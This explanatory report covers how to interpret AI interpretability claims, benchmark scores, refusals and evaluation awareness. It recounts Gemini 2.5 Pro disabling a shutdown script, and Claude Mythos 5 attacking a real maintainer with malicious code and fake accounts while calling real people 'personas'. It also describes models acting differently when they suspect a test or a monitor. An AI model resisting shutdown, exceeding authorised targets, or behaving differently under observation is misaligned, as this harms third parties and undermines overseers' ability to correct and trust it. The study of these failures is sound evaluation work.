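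Low-precision arithmetic can also make a rerun's results differ slightly when the computer groups the inputs differently. In Yavuz's experiments, this shifted some measured effects by up to 0.5 logits, enough to change a close decision. The researcher must also say whether later layers may respond to the intervention, since that determines whether the rerun measures a total or a direct effect. And if the model was talking to a person or using a live website, rerunning the model doesn't rerun the person or the website.

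### Do networks have well-defined causal variables?

A rerun can answer a question only if someone has specified the change. Hernán and Taubman make this point about obesity in a passage that *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* quotes. They argue that the outcome under "a BMI of 20" is too vague to define an effect, because nobody knows how each person came to have that weight. Exercise and liposuction could bring a person to the same weight with different effects on the risk of death.

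Other researchers think this goes too far. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that obesity and high blood pressure would no longer count as causes. Pearl argues in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* that causal relations exist whether or not anyone intervenes. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* is closer to Hernán's position and argues that the imagined intervention should be specific but doesn't have to be feasible.

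An activation easily meets Hernán's standard, because an instruction such as "set the output of this attention head to these 64 numbers" leaves nothing vague. "Honesty" and "recognising that a request is harmful" are more like obesity, because a researcher could change them in several ways. The researcher could reword the prompt, add a steering vector at any of several layers, or fine-tune the model, and each method may have different side effects. The question "Would the model have complied if it had not recognised the request as harmful?" therefore has no single answer until the researcher names a method. Even if Pearl is right that the causal relation exists whether or not a method is named, an experiment measures the effect of the particular change the researcher made.

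Researchers can also give a variable the wrong name. Joshi and colleagues give the example of texts in which sentiment and topic always change together. A method trained on such texts may find a real internal direction, but researchers can't tell from the data whether to call it sentiment or topic. To separate the two, they need texts in which one changes without the other. The label would be more credible if the direction kept its effect across different kinds of text, though this wouldn't prove that the model has one variable for the concept.

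### How often does the wording go beyond the evidence?

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models. Each claim got two ratings from 1 to 3, one for the level of evidence the method provides and one for the level the wording implies. In the wording rating, for example, "predicts" counts as 1, "causally affects" as 2, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as 3. One claim had no valid rating for its method, which left 185.

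| Wording compared with evidence | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No higher | 86 | 46.5% |
| One level higher | 76 | 41.1% |
| Two levels higher | 23 | 12.4% |

Of the claims, 53.5 percent were open to a stronger reading than the evidence supports (95 percent confidence interval about 44 to 63 percent). The share falls to 47.0 percent without the 12 claims that were open to a stronger reading only because of conventional wording, such as "the" in "the circuit".

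Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main ratings with human oversight, and seven language models, including Opus, then rated the same claims using a fixed prompt. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. α was 0.66 for the method's level but 0.56 for both the wording's level and the gap between the two levels, below the 0.6 threshold they had set in advance for substantial agreement.

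The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34 percent for one model to 66 percent for another. Opus found a gap in 41.9 percent of claims on the second pass. Joshi and colleagues call 47 to 54 percent their robust conclusion, but a different annotator, or the same one using a different procedure, can produce a figure outside that range.

The rating scale is inconsistent too. The annotators' instructions put "encodes" at level 3, while Joshi and colleagues' checklist for other researchers puts it at level 1. If a paper trains a probe and says the model "encodes" grammar, its claim is two levels too high under the instructions but correct under the checklist. The instructions also treat "the circuit" as a level 3 claim because it implies there is only one, but elsewhere in the paper Joshi and colleagues say that uniqueness is a problem of identifiability, not of levels.

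The papers were not a random sample, and the annotators rated "may encode" the same as "encodes". The study is reasonable evidence that strong causal wording is common in this field, but it isn't good evidence of how common it is. Joshi and colleagues add that the study doesn't show that the papers' findings are wrong or that their authors meant the stronger reading. Loose wording does more harm in written safety claims because their readers may not know the field's conventions.

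### Is it enough that a method works?

Neel Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that they had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, partly because later layers compensate for interventions and make the results harder to interpret. They now judge their work by proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that track progress towards a goal for future ones. A task is a good proxy if success on it would convince researchers that they were closer to the goal.

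The team came to this view through their work on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features with only a few active at a time. For months they measured how accurately the features reconstructed the activations, but this taught them little about whether the features were useful. They learned more when they tested a prediction that probes built on these features would work better on unfamiliar data, and found that the probes mostly did not.

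Researchers can also use proxy tasks to test their understanding of a mechanism. For example, if a single direction controls refusal, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. This is again the identifiability requirement. They think the probes failed on unfamiliar data because the training data had not determined which features would carry over.

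Google DeepMind studied a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown did, it always complied. But a model that tends to resist shutdown unless the prompt explicitly gives it priority could pass the same test. The new prompt is a useful fix either way, but a confused model and a resistant one could still behave differently when nobody has stated the priority.

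The two sides agree more than this exchange suggests. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector could do well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", while missing strategic deception. It advises researchers to test on different data to find such failures. Joshi and colleagues want the same tests, but believe theory can predict which ones a method will fail.

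They have not yet shown this. Their examples explain failures that researchers had already found, and testing the theory's advance predictions is left to future work. Proofs of identifiability also rest on assumptions about the data, which someone would have to check in deployment. Leo Gao defends the goal of full understanding on different grounds in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, arguing that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is really going on.

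The pragmatic standard is probably enough for a developer choosing between two monitoring tools, provided the tests resemble deployment. It isn't enough for someone who claims to know why a model refuses, because a tool can work for reasons its makers misunderstand.

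## What does a benchmark score estimate?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. If a model solves 30 of 100 tasks, its 30 percent score is a fact about that test and seems to need no counterfactual, but people use the score to judge how the model would do on other tasks, with other software around it, or for someone who wants to misuse it. Those judgments are about counterfactuals, and the model's success rate in each case may differ from 30 percent.

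*Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) adapts ICH's framework to machine learning. An evaluator first states the evaluation's purpose and names the model, then defines the estimand, and then chooses an estimator and a way to measure uncertainty. The table matches the attributes of a trial's estimand to their counterparts in a benchmark.

| Clinical trial | Benchmark | Place in Binette and Reiter's framework |
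|---|---|---|
| Population of patients | The tasks to which the score should apply | Scope |
| Treatments compared | The model and its setup, such as its prompts, tools and budget | Subject of the evaluation, named before the estimand |
| Variable measured in each patient | The score on each task | Metric |
| Population-level summary | The average score, or another summary | Aggregation |
| Handling of intercurrent events | What happens to the score if the model refuses, crashes or runs out of time | Data acquisition and handling is the closest match |

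An evaluator could follow these steps and still forget to specify the software around the model, because the framework has no separate entry for it.

Binette and Reiter also depart from ICH by making data collection part of the estimand. In their example, a system groups patents by inventor. Annotators checked it by correcting the obvious errors in its own groupings, which favoured the system. Binette and Reiter say the stated estimand should have been the difference between the system's groupings and the corrected version. That would be more honest than a caveat about bias. But readers usually want to know the system's true accuracy, and ICH's rule against letting data collection determine the estimand would keep true accuracy as the estimand. An evaluator who can't measure true accuracy can state both quantities.

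### A ranking that depends on the mix of tasks

In one example, Binette and Reiter used a benchmark of tasks in which language models have to format data in a specified way. They sorted the tasks by how well a group of models did on them, then compared two small open-weight models.

| Model | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 88% | 36% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 45% |

If 60 percent of a benchmark's tasks are easy and 40 percent are hard, Llama scores 67.2 and Mistral 66.0. If the proportions are reversed, Mistral scores 59.0 and Llama 56.8. Llama scores higher only when more than about 53 percent of the tasks are easy. A company whose own tasks are mostly hard would choose the worse model for its purposes if it relied on the first benchmark. Each ranking is correct for its own mix of tasks, and "better at following formatting instructions" has no definite meaning until someone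 specifies that mix.

Binette and Reiter suggest specifying the population with prompt templates or a program that generates prompts. If no single population suits every user, evaluators can report separate scores for narrow groups of tasks and let users weight them. Binette and Reiter accept that the choice of weights is always subjective.

### The setup is part of what is tested

Elicitation means the prompts, tools, fine-tuning and attempts used to bring out a model's ability in a test. Some of it is built into the harness, the software that passes tasks to the model, carries out its actions and manages its memory.

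ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Its score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. In November 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, listed in its *Results* a score of 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

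ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for the earlier GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarises long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
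| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

All twelve runs tested the same model. The adapted setup added 36 to 81 points, so even the effect of the setup has no single value. More reasoning raised the score a lot in the standard setup (apart from the unusual result with no reasoning) but hardly at all in the adapted one, where there was little room left to improve.

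OpenAI had objected to the standard setup a few months earlier. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and removed its oldest moves from view once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI recommends testing models with these settings because its own products use them. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that leaving out provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

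Each side is defending a reasonable estimand. The standard setup measures how models compare with the same minimal interface, and the adapted one measures how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. Medical researchers can similarly compare two drugs at the same dose or each at its recommended dose. ARC Prize now describes these as separate questions and has promised to report both. But using the same interface can still favour one model. OpenAI trains its models to rely on retained reasoning, so removing it may hurt their performance more than that of a model trained without it.

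When a comparison changes both the model and the setup, the difference in scores can't be attributed to either alone. ARC Prize's list of results gives 7.78 percent for GPT-5.6 and 99.95 percent for GPT-6 in the same column, a rise of 92 points in two months, but the lower score comes from the standard setup and the higher one from the adapted setup. With the standard setup for both, the rise is still very large, at 55 points. The near-perfect score needed the newer model as well as the adapted setup, since similar settings had brought GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3 percent on the public games. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is therefore wrong to credit the setup alone.

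### On a budget, at best and in ordinary use

Let V(s) be a model's average score on a population of tasks with setup s. "How capable is this model?" can then refer to several quantities:

| Target | Definition | A question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ability under a fixed budget | The highest V(s) among setups that cost no more than a stated amount | What could someone with $20,000 do with the model? |
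| Best ability anyone could bring out | The highest V(s) among all possible setups | Could the model ever do this? |
| Typical behaviour in use | V(s) averaged over the setups that people use, on the tasks they bring | How often will the model succeed for its users? |

GPT-6 Astra's standard run at maximum effort cost $26,098, while the run with no reasoning cost $49,791 and scored much lower. A budget limit of $30,000 would exclude every standard run except the maximum-effort one, which scored highest. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* states a limit of $10,000 per system, which all twelve runs exceed.

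Apart from sampling error, a test can only show that the best ability anyone could bring out of a model is at least as high as its score, because someone may later find a better setup. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models larger budgets, summaries of long histories and repeated submissions, but used only one kind of agent software, so it calls its results a "conservative lower bound". A high score is good evidence that a model can do something, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it can't. In July 2026, someone who took GPT-5.6 Sol's 13.3 percent on the public games as its limit would have underestimated it by at least 25 percentage points.

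The number of attempts is also part of the setup. Suppose one model always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 50 percent chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both average 50 percent. With five attempts at each task, the steady model still solves 50 percent at least once. The erratic one solves 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97 percent, at least once, but only 3 percent all five times. An attacker who can check the results and try again benefits more from the erratic model. A user who needs the same task done reliably every day is better off with the steady one, if it can solve that task.

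*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tests coding agents five times on each of 100 tasks. It reports the average score, the average of each task's best run, the number of tasks with at least one fully successful run, and the number where all five runs succeeded. Readers can then choose the measure that fits their purpose.

### Elicitation and dangerous abilities

The evidence about dangerous tasks is less direct than the evidence about harmless puzzle games. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites a 2024 finding by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR found that on certain agentic tasks, changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version. A test of a new model with poor elicitation could therefore miss a larger gain than the one it was meant to detect.

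*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) examined how question format and the software around a model affect its measured safety. It uses results on less dangerous behaviour to predict that multiple-choice questions will give a misleading picture of chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks. It leaves testing this prediction to later research and calls that test the most important extension of the work.

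Evaluators therefore can't correct a hacking or biology score by adding a standard allowance for better elicitation. For one model on one games benchmark, that allowance would have ranged from 36 to 81 points, and there is no reason to expect those numbers to apply to hacking or biology. Evaluators need to try several elicitation methods on the dangerous tasks.

Published cyber results depend on choices such as how many attempts the model gets. The developer Simon Willison lists a score of 99.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra at working out what compiled programs do "within four attempts". That may be the right number for an attacker who can try four times, but it doesn't measure how often a single attempt succeeds.

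### When the model refuses

Suppose a benchmark has 100 dangerous tasks. A model refuses 40, attempts 60 and solves 30. Its developer then trains a version not to refuse, and this version solves 42. A refusal is an intercurrent event because it occurs after the test starts and changes what an unsolved task means. When the model refuses a task, it may or may not have been able to solve it.

| Score | Calculation | Handling of refusals | Question answered |
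|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 ÷ 100 | Count them as failures, a composite strategy | How often does the released model solve these tasks for someone who asks in the same way as the test? |
| 50% | 30 ÷ 60 | Leave those tasks out | How often does the model succeed when it agrees to try? |
| 42% | 42 ÷ 100 | Train the model not to refuse, a hypothetical strategy | How many of the tasks can the model solve after this training? |

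The 42 percent score is the most suitable of these for a claim about misuse by a determined attacker, especially if the model's weights are public, because anyone who has them can attempt the same training. The 30 percent score suits a claim about what the released product does for people who ask plainly and give up when it refuses. A developer who presents it as the model's ability understates the danger. Presenting 42 percent as the product's behaviour ignores refusals that do stop some people.

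A legitimate security tester might want to know the 50 percent figure, but it is a poor measure of ability. If the retrained version still solves the original 30 tasks, it solves only 12 of the 40 that the released model refused, or 30 percent, so the refused tasks were harder than the attempted ones. Leaving out refusals also raises the score of a model that refuses hard tasks. A model that attempted only the 20 easiest and solved 18 would score 90 percent. Two models that refuse different tasks would also be scored on different sets of tasks.

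The 42 percent is also hard to interpret, because "if the model had not refused" is as vague as "if the patient had not stopped the drug". An attacker might get around refusals by rewording the request, splitting it into innocent-looking steps, or fine-tuning the model. Retraining the model not to refuse can also change its ability. The retrained version might have solved 27 of the 60 tasks that the original attempted and 15 of the 40 it refused, which also makes 42. In that case, retraining reduced the model's ability on tasks it was already willing to do, and a method that did less damage might give a higher total. The developer can check this by comparing the two versions task by task.

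A benchmark also needs a rule for scoring missing outputs. When a model fails to produce a full set of outputs, ARC Prize marks the remaining tasks as incorrect on its leaderboard. This is sensible for judging a system as it stands, but the score can understate what the model could do with more time or without a technical fault.

### From the test items to other tasks

If the 100 tasks are a random sample from a large population, chance in the choice of tasks makes the score of 42 percent uncertain. Its standard error is

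√(0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.049

A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, from 32 to 52 percent. If evaluators drew many new samples of 100 tasks and calculated an interval from each, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the score for the whole population.

This interval covers only uncertainty from the choice of tasks, not from what the evaluators held fixed. It doesn't account for a better setup, which changed GPT-6 Astra's score by 36 points or more, or for a grader that consistently makes the same mistake. It also omits any difference between the population of tasks the evaluators sampled and the tasks an attacker would face.

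The interval for each model in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* describes how much the score would change with a different but equally reasonable set of tasks. In contrast, an experiment in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) estimates the score on an existing pool of questions. The evaluator knows the correct grades for only some of the answers, and the uncertainty comes from which ones those are. Grading the whole pool would remove that uncertainty, but not the uncertainty about tasks outside the pool.

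Repeating the same tasks doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from testing only a sample of tasks. Suppose a model scores 50 percent on 100 tasks and gets the same result every time it repeats a task. If it attempts each task five times, an evaluator who treats the 500 attempts as independent gets a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. The correct figure is still 5 points, because the repeats add no information about new tasks.

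A comparison of two models on the same tasks can be more precise than either score. Suppose one model solves 50 of 100 tasks, and the other solves 44 of those 50 and nothing else. The intervals for their separate scores overlap heavily. But the models differ on only six tasks, all in favour of the first, and the interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 11 points. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* uses this kind of paired comparison to rank models, because some tasks are hard for every model and comparing scores task by task removes that variation in difficulty.

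Random sampling can still mislead if the score depends on the size of the test. Binette and Reiter had two models sort 400 photographs of 40 people by identity. They scored the models on pairs of photographs with the F-score, which falls when a model groups different people together or separates photographs of the same person. On the full set, the models scored 0.87 and 0.73. When they were scored on ten randomly chosen people at a time, the model that had scored 0.73 averaged 0.90 and scored higher than the other in 66 percent of the comparisons. A set of ten people has 10 non-matching pairs for every matching one, while the full set has about 43, so a model that tends to confuse different people has fewer chances to do so in the small test.

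Most benchmarks are not random samples from any population of tasks, so how far a score generalises is largely a matter of judgement. Willison lists GPT-6 Astra's scores on two sets of security tasks as 100 percent on ExploitBench and 42.4 percent on ExploitGym. An evaluator who saw only the ExploitBench score could easily conclude that the model succeeds at nearly any task of this kind. A confidence interval over ExploitBench's items would not have revealed the mistake, because ExploitGym's tasks come from a different population.

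### Rare failures

An accurate average can still give little warning of a rare disaster. In another experiment, Binette and Reiter used a linear regression and a decision tree to predict house prices in small areas of California. Over all the areas, the root mean squared error was about $200,000 for the linear model and $74,000 for the tree. They repeatedly drew 2,000 training examples and compared the models by cross-validation, which tests a model on examples left out of its training. Cross-validation picked the linear model 75.3 percent of the time, despite its larger error over all the areas.

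The method was almost exactly right on average over 50,000 repetitions, but most individual samples ranked the models wrongly, and an evaluator has only one sample. The linear model's large error came from a few unusual areas, where it sometimes predicted prices of minus several million dollars. It looked like the better model in samples without such areas, but its measured error could be enormous when they were included.

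Safety tests have the same difficulty when a failure is rare but serious. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0 percent. This is good evidence of a large improvement on such tasks, but the number of runs limits how low a failure rate the test can establish.

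If each run has an independent chance p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, which gives an approximate 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate:

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

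If failure depends mainly on the task, five runs on each of 100 tasks give an effective sample size closer to 100 than 500. An average also counts trivial and catastrophic failures equally unless each task's score reflects the damage. For rare failures, evaluators can search for situations that cause them instead of sampling at random. A search can prove that a failure is possible, but it doesn't estimate how often the failure will happen in use.

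Even 30,000 test runs without a failure put an upper bound on the failure rate in use only if the test tasks resemble the ones users give the model and the model behaves the same way when a task looks like a test.

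## What does a test say about a model that suspects it is being tested?

Developers test models mainly to learn how they will behave in use. The results are harder to interpret when a model shows evaluation awareness, meaning it recognises, whether or not it says so, that it may be in a test. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse when it doesn't suspect one.

Suppose evaluators run a model 200 times, half in tempting scenarios, where misconduct would help it finish its task, and half in ordinary ones. The model never misbehaves when it suspects a test.

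| | Tempting scenarios | Ordinary scenarios | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Runs where the model voices suspicion | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Runs where it voices none | 20 | 90 | 110 |
| Runs with misconduct, all without suspicion | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Runs with misconduct if it had believed every run was real | 40 | 10 | 50 |

Nobody can observe the last row. In real use, this model meets one tempting situation for every nine ordinary ones and never suspects a test. "How often does it misbehave?" then has four answers:

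| Target | Calculation | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in the test | 17 ÷ 200 | 8.5% |
| Behaviour in real use | 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 10% | 13% |
| Behaviour in the test if the model believed every run was real | 50 ÷ 200 | 25% |
| Behaviour in the test runs where it voiced no suspicion | 17 ÷ 110 | 15.5% |

In drug-trial terms, a model's suspicion that it is being tested is an intercurrent event. The 8.5 percent figure follows a treatment policy strategy because it includes the effects of whatever suspicion arises. The 25 percent figure follows a hypothetical strategy, estimating what the result would be if the model had no such suspicion.

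Models in real situations sometimes think they are in a test, so a test that a model believes is real would not always reproduce real use, even with the right mix of tasks. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes four such cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet, and Claude broke into other organisations' systems.

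Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, cite an OpenAI figure that 0.76 percent of the company's internal deployment traffic showed simulation awareness. If a model did harm in half of such cases, it would do so 3,800 times per million uses. They therefore advise evaluators to treat misconduct in a test as important evidence even when the model's output includes a claim that nothing around it is real.

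### Dropping the suspicious runs

An evaluator trying to estimate the 25 percent might discard the 90 runs where the model voiced suspicion and analyse the rest. The result, 15.5 percent, is too low because most of the discarded runs were tempting. Clinical trial researchers make a similar mistake when they compare only the patients who took their assigned drug.

Analyzing the two kinds of scenario separately fixes the problem here. When the model did not suspect a test, it misbehaved in 8 of 20 tempting runs (40 percent) and 9 of 90 ordinary ones (10 percent), and the average of the two rates is 25 percent. This works only because, within each kind, chance alone decided which runs aroused suspicion.

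Now suppose another model goes through a single scenario 100 times. In 50 runs it thinks through the consequences, remarks that this could be a test, and would have behaved well even without that suspicion. In the other 50 it acts hastily, voices no suspicion, and misbehaves 20 times. The misbehavior rate in the runs without suspicion is 40 percent, but if the model had believed every run was real, the overall rate would have been 20 percent. Discarding suspicious runs can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, and the evaluator can't tell which from the remaining runs.

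Some automated tests select runs in a similar way. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, used a tool called Petri, in which one language model, the evaluator, plays the users and computer systems that the tested model deals with. When the tested model refuses or says it may be in a test, the evaluator can go back to an earlier point and try another approach, so one scenario can have several branches. Souly and colleagues report separate outcomes for the last branch, for any branch, and for the average over branches.

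Using only the last branch keeps every scenario in the sample, which avoids the problem in the 200-run example. It doesn't avoid the problem in the 100-run example, because the evaluator model may keep trying until it gets a branch where the tested model rushes ahead. The evaluator may also stop at a branch where it failed to notice the tested model's suspicion, though Souly and colleagues expect this effect to be minor with current models.

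### Four ways to count awareness

In December, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. Evaluators who kept only the other 4 percent would have 12 runs left out of 300. Even if they saw no misconduct in those 12, the true rate of misconduct could be as high as 22 percent.

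The 96 percent is not the share of runs where awareness changed what the model did, or even the share where the model was convinced. Other published figures measure other things:

| What the researchers counted | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning raises the possibility of an alignment evaluation, in UK AISI's pre-release test | Mythos 5.2 | 96% |
| The same, in simulated hacking challenges | Mythos 5 | 2% |
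| Asked afterwards what those challenges were for, the model names alignment testing | Mythos 5 | 45% |
| Internal readings link awareness to a choice the model made, in Anthropic's audits | Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The second and third rows come from Järviniemi and colleagues' experiments. Mythos 5 could often work out the purpose of the test when asked, but it almost never brought the subject up itself. It may have suspected the purpose all along, or the question may have prompted the thought.

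*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the 43 percent figure, which comes from Anthropic. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected evaluation awareness to a concrete choice. Among earlier models, the share of transcripts with such a score was 32 percent for Opus 5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 36 percent for Opus 5.5.

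This comes closer to an effect on behaviour, but the connection is a judge's interpretation of one run, and the model might have chosen better or worse without the awareness. As cheema objects, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. A model has what cheema calls evaluation invariance if it behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. For such a model, even 96 percent awareness doesn't distort the results. Anthropic asks for evaluation invariance in the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

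Counts of voiced suspicion can be misleading. Claude Mythos Preview made about 30 percent more comments about being tested than Claude Opus 4.6 did, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings. Anthropic attributed the increase more to extra refusals and their wording than to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests. Models may also write less when they think someone is reading, so a model may suspect a test without saying so. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's findings, mentions an OpenAI test in which agents wrote much less reasoning once they were told that a monitor was watching.

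Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tests models for deception, examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and found no extreme misconduct. But the models talked about being tested so often that Apollo drew no conclusion about their alignment, doubting it could learn much without a good deal more work. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes this account from Anthropic's system card, the report on a model's tests that its developer publishes at release.

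### Telling the model that the target is real

If suspicion distorts a test, one remedy is to tell the model the situation is real. UK AISI had a strong reason to try this after an incident in July 2026. It had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with open internet access and the usual cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In its notes, the model called the people involved "personas".

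Järviniemi and colleagues investigated whether Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the maintainer was simulated. Models on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed wording that described real people as simulated. They then inserted as many as 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the maintainer was not an authorised target, and that an attack would have real consequences. Mythos 5 continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while another model made up the results of its actions, so nothing reached the internet. The researchers did 25 runs at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

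The clarifications did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, about four were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. In an added section, the researchers then told the model that the maintainers were real third parties, not to attack them, and to undo what it had already done. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

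This is a clean estimate of the effect of adding true statements to the model's notes after it has prepared an attack. The clarifications could have had a small effect that 25 runs would miss, but an attack rate below about 89 percent would rarely produce 25 attacks in a row. Mythos 5 wasn't simply ignoring the summary, since the explicit ban stopped most of the attacks.

The experiment doesn't estimate the effect of believing that the maintainer was real. A model may not believe what it is told, or may stop believing it, just as a patient assigned a drug may not take it or may stop taking it. When the researchers asked the same question after every turn of the runs with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although it had seen little new evidence for this. So the replays can't show how it would have acted if it had kept believing that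 the maintainer was real.

Treating the stated belief as a cause of the attack may also be wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90 percent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file in the project that showed only that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", in which the model's approach to the task shapes its conclusions about what is real. If they are right, the model says "this is only a simulation" partly because it has decided to attack, and an evaluator who discarded runs containing that statement would be discarding attacks.

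The replays begin partway through one attack in one hacking challenge, so they also don't measure how often Mythos 5 would start such an attack in real use, with or without its usual safeguards.

### Better behaviour or better recognition?

Järviniemi and colleagues also placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

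| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Anthropic's models behaved much better after Mythos 5, but the later ones also suspected an alignment test far more often. Better training would also reduce bad behaviour in real use, but better recognition of tests might not. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which explanation is right. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the improvement to training. Their caution is justified because recognition and good behaviour rise together in these data.

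GPT-6 Astra's 32 percent may instead be too high. In 89 percent of its runs, the model stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish this simulation awareness from suspecting an alignment test. A model that thinks it is attacking a fake website may be more willing to attack, in which case the test overstates its misconduct. If it thinks someone is checking its conduct, it may behave better, and the test then understates its misconduct. These two errors don't reliably cancel, so the table doesn't show how GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 would rank in real use.

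### Suppressing the recognition

Developers who can change a model's internal values have another option. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 2025, described experiments that suppressed internal representations of being tested, and its card for Claude Mythos Preview, in 2026, described similar ones. In outline, the researchers:

1. Collect inputs that look like tests and inputs that look like real use.
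2. Record the model's activations on both, and find a direction or feature that separates them.
3. Repeat the behavioural tests while weakening that direction, for example by replacing the activations h with h − αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength.
4. Compare the rate of misconduct with and without the suppression.

The last step estimates how much the recognition was holding misconduct down in the test. The rate under suppression is meant to estimate the third target, behaviour if the model believed that the situation was real. To serve as an estimate of behaviour in real use, it needs all of the following to hold:

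- The direction represents the recognition of tests. Test scenarios also tend to be more dramatic, dangerous and implausible than ordinary requests, so a direction that separates the two may represent any of these.
- Suppression removes all the recognition. The model may represent it in several places, or later layers may restore part of it.
- Suppression changes nothing else that affects behaviour, such as the model's competence, its caution or its tendency to refuse.
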